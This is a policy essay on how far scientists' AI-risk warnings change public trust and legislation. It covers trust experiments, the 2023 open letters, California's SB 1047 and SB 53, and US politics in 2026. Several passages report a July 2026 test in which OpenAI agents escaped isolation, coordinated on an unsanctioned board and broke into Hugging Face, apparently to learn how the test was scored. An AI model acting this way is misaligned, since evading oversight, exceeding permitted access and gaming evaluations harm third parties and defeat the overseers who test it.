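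Focus groups run in July and August 2026 offer similar evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants found the catastrophic risks much more plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people at random, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from dropping the executives. They did not test warnings from an independent scientist. Still, first-round participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that a campaign for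 regulation may not need anyone to vouch for the most frightening claims.

### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Many scientists avoid taking sides because they fear the public will stop believing them. In 2007 Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, described four roles scientists can take, and the debate usually uses his terms. A "pure scientist" stays out of policy, a "science arbiter" answers factual questions, an "issue advocate" argues for a particular choice, and an "honest broker" sets out the range of choices. Hinton was plainly an issue advocate when he asked two attorneys general to stop a named company's plan.

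The largest loss of trust in these experiments came from a party-political endorsement. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. A random half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the previous year, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom fifth.

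| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Asked to read *Nature* on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The loss of trust affected behaviour as well. When offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*. Reading about the endorsement lowered that share by 14.2 percentage points. It did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. Zhang measured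 these effects only once, immediately after people read the message, and left open whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising Trump's record without endorsing his opponent.

Hinton's objection to OpenAI was closer to that untested case, or to ordinary policy advocacy, which seems to do much less harm. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by one of the researchers, describes the experiment, which the team published in 2017. The posts ranged from a recent finding about carbon dioxide to calls for specific policies. Wilson's credibility held up with five of them, including one calling for limits on emissions from coal plants. It fell only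 when he called for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

"No harm" here means no large harm. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* gives the exact sample size as 1,235, or about 200 people per post if the groups were equal. A comparison of that size will often miss a fall smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. It would have caught a fall as large as the one in trust in *Nature*, but could easily have missed a loss of 0.13 or 0.16. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, warned in a commentary quoted in Taylor & Francis' *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* that the findings did not give scientists a "green light" to say anything they liked.

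A scientist's credibility depends on both the subject and the proposal. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested scientists' statements on four subjects with 2,453 American adults. After finding errors in their data, they published new figures in *Correction* (2019). Compared with giving information only, making a controversial proposal lowered credibility for flu (a coefficient of −0.38), raised it for severe weather (+0.26) and made no difference for climate change (−0.01). Credibility depended heavily on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

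Advocacy can even improve a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults either a professor's neutral text about replacing garden tiles with plants or a version in which the professor urged readers to do it. Those who read the second version rated the professor as more credible overall, especially for caring about society, but were no more likely to feel called to act. Replacing garden tiles is uncontroversial, so the result may not carry over to a dispute with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

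More disruptive activism does seem to reduce a scientist's credibility. In *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism*, 491 people rated a climate scientist who engaged in conventional activism as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who only explained science to the public, but found both equally persuasive. In a second study of 636 people, a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience was also rated less competent and more hypocritical, and trust in the scientist's whole field fell too. Signing an open letter to a state official is mild by comparison, so on this evidence Hinton probably lost little credibility by doing so. However, none of these experiments tested a computer scientist criticising a company.

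### What warnings about AI do to public opinion

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

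The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction, but in the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause the immediate harms than the existential ones.

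This is good evidence against the idea that one kind of worry crowds out the other for ordinary readers. Regulators may be different, because they have limited staff and money, and a citizen can worry about two things more easily than an agency can investigate them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, raises a similar reservation about funding and regulatory attention. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warning, so their results measure the effect of the message rather than of a scientist's name.

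A few recent experiments vary who delivers the message. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,142 Americans were given a positive text about AI's environmental effects, a negative text or no text. Each text was attributed either to a scientist or to a news report. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it was attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when it was attributed to a news report.

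The negative text also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, by 7.6 points in the scientist's version and 5.4 points for the two versions together. But the difference between messengers was significant for only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that result may well be chance. The scientist was unnamed and not famous, and the news version reported much the same research. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether the label "scientist" adds much, but it didn't test the effect of a Nobel laureate's name.

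In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang showed 635 adults in China mock social media posts about AI risks from six kinds of source, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system (*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Others could use the published dataset to check whether scientists were more credible than the other sources, but only about 53 people saw each of the 12 versions of the post, too few to detect a small difference.

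Surveys suggest that scientists start with more public trust than companies. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one person in five trusted nobody. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people thought that AI research was having unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted these views much less than it predicted views of climate science, so an AI researcher who speaks out may face less partisan hostility than a climate scientist would.

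None of this amounts to political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk did worst with every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. It also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous open letters and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers were arguing for campaigns about everyday harms, and a search trend cannot isolate one cause. But the timing fits the OpenAI case, in which the attorneys general also pressed the company on safety after those reports.

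### When Hinton and LeCun disagree

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, so a reader who knows no computer science cannot settle the argument by comparing their credentials. LeCun worked for Meta when the April letter came out, and the reader might discount his optimism for that reason, but he could have held the same opinion without the job.

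How much the disagreement should matter depends on how one weighs it. A reader who averages a 15% chance of extinction, the middle of Hinton's range, with a chance close to zero gets about 7.5%, which is still alarming. A reader who thinks governments should wait until experts agree would not want them to act yet. Haas's theory predicts something closer to the second response, because an epistemic community gets much of its influence from its members' agreement.

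There is little direct evidence about how people respond to scientists' objections. In a survey of about 570 people by the research group AI Impacts, participants who read counterarguments alongside arguments for AI risk lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Those who read only the arguments for risk raised their estimate by 1.3% on average. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. If they are right, a rebuttal from someone like LeCun could cancel the small effect of a warning like Hinton's, though AI Impacts tested the effect of arguments, not of famous people.

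People who already know the subject may also react differently from newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after an event at Harvard University, 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Any self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them. The samples were tiny, and the reported likelihood ratio for newcomers, 512 to 1, is what would result if nine people had changed their estimates, all in the same direction. There was also no control group, and people who attend such an event are hardly typical.

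An official could instead ask what the whole field thinks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and contrasts their worries with the prominent warnings of extinction. However, Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That is below Hinton's estimate but far from LeCun's view. The results depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

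Experts may disagree about AI risk for more reasons than unfamiliarity with each other's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them into two clusters of opinion. The experts were also randomly assigned to read Stuart Russell, two other writers on technological danger, or an ordinary magazine article about AI. This experiment can show whether a passage changes experts' views, but it cannot show whether Russell's reputation or his reasoning caused the change, because the passages made different arguments.

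The quarrel mattered less for OpenAI's restructuring, because the April letter based its legal argument on the charity's stated purpose. That argument would hold even if LeCun were right about extinction. Doubt about the danger weakens the case for urgency, and perhaps the press's interest, but has little bearing on what the directors owed the charity.

### Computer scientists and corporate law

Hinton can speak with authority about how AI systems learn and why they might be hard to control, and his time at Google gave him some experience of how commercial pressure affects research. But lawyers are better placed to judge whether Delaware law allows a charity to exchange control of a business for shares.

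Hinton did not answer this question alone. The April 2025 signatories included legal scholars and two economists with Nobel Prizes. One of the economists, Oliver Hart, is a better authority on this question than Hinton. Hart won his prize for work on contracts, including the problem of who should hold control when a contract cannot foresee every situation. OpenAI's founders faced a version of that problem when they tried to bind a company to a mission decades before anyone could know what AGI would look like.

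That is a good defence of the letter, but it makes Hinton's own contribution smaller. If the legal argument was sound, the attorneys general could have accepted it from the law professors. Hinton could add publicity and a judgement about what was at stake if nonprofit control failed. The defence is also weaker for his statement of December 2024, which Encode released without the economists and law professors who joined him the following April.

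### From survey respondents to officials

Most people in these experiments read a short text alone and answered questions within minutes. Bonta and Jennings had months, their own lawyers, access to OpenAI's documents and the power to sue. OpenAI's directors had legal duties and heard the company's side in far more detail than the critics'. An effect of 0.28 points on a five-point scale among online respondents is almost no guide to how these officials and directors would react to a letter.

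The effect on officials could be smaller, because they know more to begin with, or larger, because an official who finds a letter unconvincing may still act on it, expecting voters or journalists to ask why Nobel laureates were ignored. Survey experiments measure whether readers change their minds, so they would miss such a response. They would also miss coordination, because participants can't act together. By 2024, many participants had probably already heard famous scientists warn about AI, so a new warning would look less effective than the first ones were.

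Surveys of officials can record their opinions and how they change over time, but not whether a particular scientist changed a particular decision. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds that officials' approval of AI varied widely depending on what it was used for. Researchers could test a scientist's influence by sending a briefing by the scientist to randomly chosen legislators' offices and comparing those legislators' later votes with those of the rest. They could not have done this for OpenAI's restructuring, because it depended on only two attorneys general and one board.

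## Have scientists' warnings changed AI law?

Scientists' warnings have changed how heads of government talk about AI, and they probably helped shape the British summit of 2023 and the scientific report that came out of it. Laws that would have been different without the warnings are much harder to find. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio backed a California bill, SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker one, SB 53, which drew on a report by experts he had chosen, including a well-known opponent of the earlier bill. American politicians became much more interested in restricting AI in 2026, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, the heads of AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown, and voters were angry about jobs and data centres.

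People who say that scientists influenced a law may mean that officials cited the scientists, changed the text in a way the scientists asked for, or made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Only the last is a counterfactual effect, and a citation is weak evidence of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 rules that American federal agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, because a record of having considered them helps a rule survive in court. A prime minister who quotes a warning does not have this legal reason to cite it, but may still want to look attentive without acting on it.

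### The two appeals of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not.

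No major laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk was already setting up a competing company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI seems to have been following its own schedule rather than complying with the letter. He was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter that the training was under way, and he complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance.

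For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the letter's earliest signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Many wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, and some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. The 37 volunteers can't represent tens of thousands of signatories, but their answers suggest that the lack of a pause is a poor measure of whether the letter achieved its purpose.

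In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered the scientists' letter with one of their own, calling for a world summit on AI. But the Act itself is weak evidence of the scientists' influence, because the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. Parliament was adding rules for general-purpose models by the spring of 2023, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had given legislators reason enough to do that.

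The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published the other appeal, a single sentence, on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed this time, with Bengio and hundreds of others. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, so it is difficult to say whether the appeal drew its authority from scientists or from AI executives.

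Two political leaders quoted it in full within five months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*) and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, read it out on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the same speech, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers" were themselves issuing warnings, which relied on the companies' authority at least as much as the scientists'.

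The extinction statement could have influenced the summit, but Britain was already interested in the subject. The government had announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April, after the pause letter and before the extinction statement. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement, and announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after it. The government would have needed time in between to settle on the idea. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to chair the taskforce.

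Sunak said Britain's answer to the warning was "not to rush to regulate", because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. He instead announced a state AI Safety Institute to test models. Many signatories of the pause letter had wanted a different response. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

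The most durable result was probably the expert panel that Sunak proposed. Bengio later led it, and nearly 100 experts from 30 countries contributed to its *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Officials can still use a standing report years later, when a one-sentence statement has lost its novelty. Legislative staff in California were using the report by September 2025.

### The veto of SB 1047

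California offers the best test so far because famous scientists endorsed a specific bill there and the governor explained his veto in writing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent the largest AI models from causing catastrophes such as attacks on infrastructure or the spread of biological weapons. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and undergo outside audits. Developers could also have been liable for catastrophic harm.

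On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation", noting that it created no licences and let companies assess their own risks. Investors had dismissed those risks as science fiction, and the professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. They answered the complaint that start-ups would leave the state by noting that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, and applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. They expressed particularly strong support for the bill's whistleblower protections.

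Hinton added in a separate statement that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the statement in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), which also reported that Musk supported it and that Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed it.

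Other scientists opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current AI boom, argued in Fortune that it would hurt academic research and open-source software, which anyone can inspect and adapt. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that he had enormous respect for her work but disagreed. Li had recently co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed the bill, which is a reason to examine her argument carefully but not to dismiss it. A letter opposing the bill, sent to the Assembly's speaker and published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cited a statistical paper to dispute the idea that large language models suddenly acquire new abilities.

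The industry was less divided. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In a letter reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight organisations, including the technology trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, asked Newsom to veto the bill.

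Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to a threshold based on a model's cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not name any of the scientists who had written to him.

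Newsom's veto was more a choice between scientists than a rejection of them. The same day, he announced that Li would help lead the state's work on guardrails for AI, with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) calls Li the "godmother of AI". Many headlines call Hinton the "godfather", so the governor could match his critics' most famous supporter with a famous adviser of his own. Wiener responded that some of the leading minds in AI had helped write SB 1047, and that it was absurd to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis.

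Hinton and Bengio's support for the bill did not prevent Newsom's veto. It may have made the veto more embarrassing, which would help explain why he promised an alternative the same day. Senator Wiener, whose bill had just failed, said the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety as an international issue, but he had an incentive to describe its effects favorably.

### What survived in SB 53

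The working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Its 23 authors included Li, Chayes and Cuéllar. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations more closely, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The table compares the two bills. It is based mainly on two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one from September 2025 and one earlier, and on a list of dropped provisions by the law firm ZwillGen.

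| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and over $100 million in cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down | Nothing |
| Safety plan | Reasonable safeguards against catastrophe | Company publishes its own plan and must follow it; no set standard |
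| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No special liability |
| Penalties | Share of the model's computing cost | Up to $1 million |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; the state's emergency office receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |

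Officials openly credited the working group. The law's text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), cites the group's report. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as responsive to the group's recommendations and includes an endorsement from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar. Judged by citations and the text of the law, these experts did far better than Hinton and Bengio had a year earlier.

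Yet the report was similar to SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that a group including Li had made recommendations that mostly mirrored the bill, though without seriously discussing liability. The similarity is clearest on computing power. Newsom had objected to a threshold based on it, but the working group thought such a threshold might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), and SB 53 uses the same figure as SB 1047. Either the experts changed the governor's mind or the threshold had never been his main concern.

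The legislature also ignored the experts when it suited the companies. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they could miss important developers. SB 53 has one anyway, based on revenue. In the final weeks, legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". There is no comparably direct record of anyone changing the text to satisfy Hinton or Bengio.

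One of the cuts mattered within a year. Legislators narrowed some reportable incidents to those that cause harm, so a company that loses control of a model does not have to report it on that ground unless somebody is killed or injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, and nobody is known to have been hurt. California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI over the break-in.

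Opposition had softened by then. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter, two industry groups as opponents, and three others as opponents unless the bill was amended. The state senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against the bill, but that some prominent critics of SB 1047 praised it, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The law mostly required companies to publish documents that many of them already published, so they had less to fear from it.

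The effect of the expert report is impossible to isolate. Between 2024 and 2025 the bill got weaker, the governor gained scientific support he could cite, and the companies objected less loudly, and any of these could explain his signature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* stresses the removal of the most controversial provisions, such as the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible. The weaker bill might have passed without a report, and a report in favour of strict liability might have been ignored.

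Hinton and Bengio can most plausibly be credited with an indirect effect. Newsom commissioned the report because he was vetoing SB 1047, and the bill might have attracted less attention without them. The committee's analysis of SB 53 also draws heavily on the report that Bengio led, and mentions the 2023 extinction statement when it discusses loss of control. The whistleblower protections that Hinton and Bengio had praised survived in a narrower form. However, Tran says support for such protections grew because of a scandal in May 2024 over OpenAI's attempt to stop departing employees from criticising it.

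SB 53 was weak by the scientists' own standards. According to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), the law provides "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety would require proven capabilities and verified compliance. Hinton and Bengio had also signed a letter, *The Merits of SB 813*, supporting another California bill that would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe. The letter called that bill the best-designed approach yet, but SB 53 contains no such certification scheme.

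### Washington in 2025

Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. If the moratorium had stayed in, companies could have used it to resist SB 53 before Newsom signed that law.

Scientists were not the main force behind that vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to remove the moratorium out of concern for children's safety online and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Forty state attorneys general had objected to the moratorium, as had many Republican governors, who did not want Congress to take away their powers. Amodei had argued against it in the New York Times. The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's chief advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and Tran notes that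 he promised to revive it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

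The federal government moved in the opposite direction at first. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The scientists had assembled an unusually broad coalition within the previous two months, and most of its members would have opposed the order.

### The break-in and the politics of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

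The break-in made the scientists' warnings easier to believe. In 2024, Hinton and his colleagues had to rebut investors who called their scenarios science fiction. In November 2026, as Common Dreams reported, Hinton could point to the break-in as an example of something that used to be science fiction. But the break-in is also the most obvious rival explanation for anything politicians did afterwards, because legislators could learn from it, rather than from scientists, that a company can lose control of its agents.

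Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act two months after the break-in and eleven months after the superintelligence statement. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

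This proposal looks closer to what the scientists asked for than any other American one. Hinton and Bengio had signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, which voters worried about their jobs or electricity bills have little reason to demand. Sanders had also discussed AI with Hinton on stage at Georgetown University in November 2025. It is reasonable to infer that the scientists influenced the text, but this doesn't show that they influenced the law, since any member of Congress can introduce a bill and most bills are never enacted.

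Trump's statements are harder to connect to scientists. In September 2026, two months after the break-in, he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In an October post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

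The president's tone changed more than his policy did. If he softened in November, he may have been responding to the election campaign, company executives or his talks with China. Hinton is an unlikely cause, because in his Guardian interview of 3 November he ridiculed the president's grasp of the subject, insulted him personally, and compared letting AI companies regulate themselves to letting tobacco companies design the warnings on their packets.

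The talks with China produced more statements than commitments. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, added that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of this.

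Scientists had done some of the preparatory work. Hinton, Bengio and senior Chinese researchers had been meeting since 2023 or soon after to draft joint statements on keeping AI under human control. But governments had their own reasons to want the same thing. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a power presidents would want to keep even without scientists' warnings.

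Appeals from company leaders also make it harder to tell how much scientists' warnings changed the law. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, as scientists had in 2023. Companies had always been able to warn legislators that restrictions would damage the industry, but that argument is much less persuasive when the head of a leading laboratory is asking to go slower. A sceptic could reply that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back Anthropic's rivals. Whatever his motive, politicians who supported a pause after September could cite someone who had something to lose from one, and he may deserve some of the credit for changing their minds.

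Voters' anger is the rival explanation that applies to the most politicians. According to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates from both parties campaigned in the November 2026 midterms on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Extinction was not among these complaints, which fits the message tests described earlier. Campaign spending by the industry and its opponents could also have mattered.

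The causes may have worked together. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials notice a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood is right, all at about the same time. In 2026 the break-in drew attention to the problem and voters supplied the mood. The scientists had spent three years promoting possible solutions, from outside testing to a ban on superintelligence. If all three conditions were necessary, the result would have been different without the scientists, even though they could not have produced it alone. Their influence would also show mostly in which restrictions politicians propose, and much less in whether they want any. This prediction can be tested against the bills of the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027.

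### Evidence in public comments

Congress does not vote on most federal regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule or a request for information, and anyone may comment. The agency must consider the comments on a proposed rule before it issues a final one. Scientists can therefore influence AI policy without any publicity. Tran and colleagues examined who supplies the evidence.

The researchers searched federal records and found 40 consultations, run by ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These received 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and comments shorter than two pages on the grounds that these rarely contain much substance. That left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited and checked its performance against 107 comments they had annotated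 by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length, organisation and consultation.

| Commenter | All sources cited, relative to businesses | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
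| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length would cite nearly ten. Businesses relied mostly on websites. This is evidence against the common fear that companies swamp regulators with technical material nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues point out that it also fits poorly with the industry's frequent demands for "evidence-based" policy.

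Universities, however, also had an interest in the research they cited. In one part of the analysis, about 40% of the works they cited were by their own people, compared with about 16% for businesses. Just 38 of the organisations that commented, including companies, universities and campaign groups, made more than half of all self-citations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 42% of the research cited. They accounted for 64% of businesses' self-citations and 39% of universities'.

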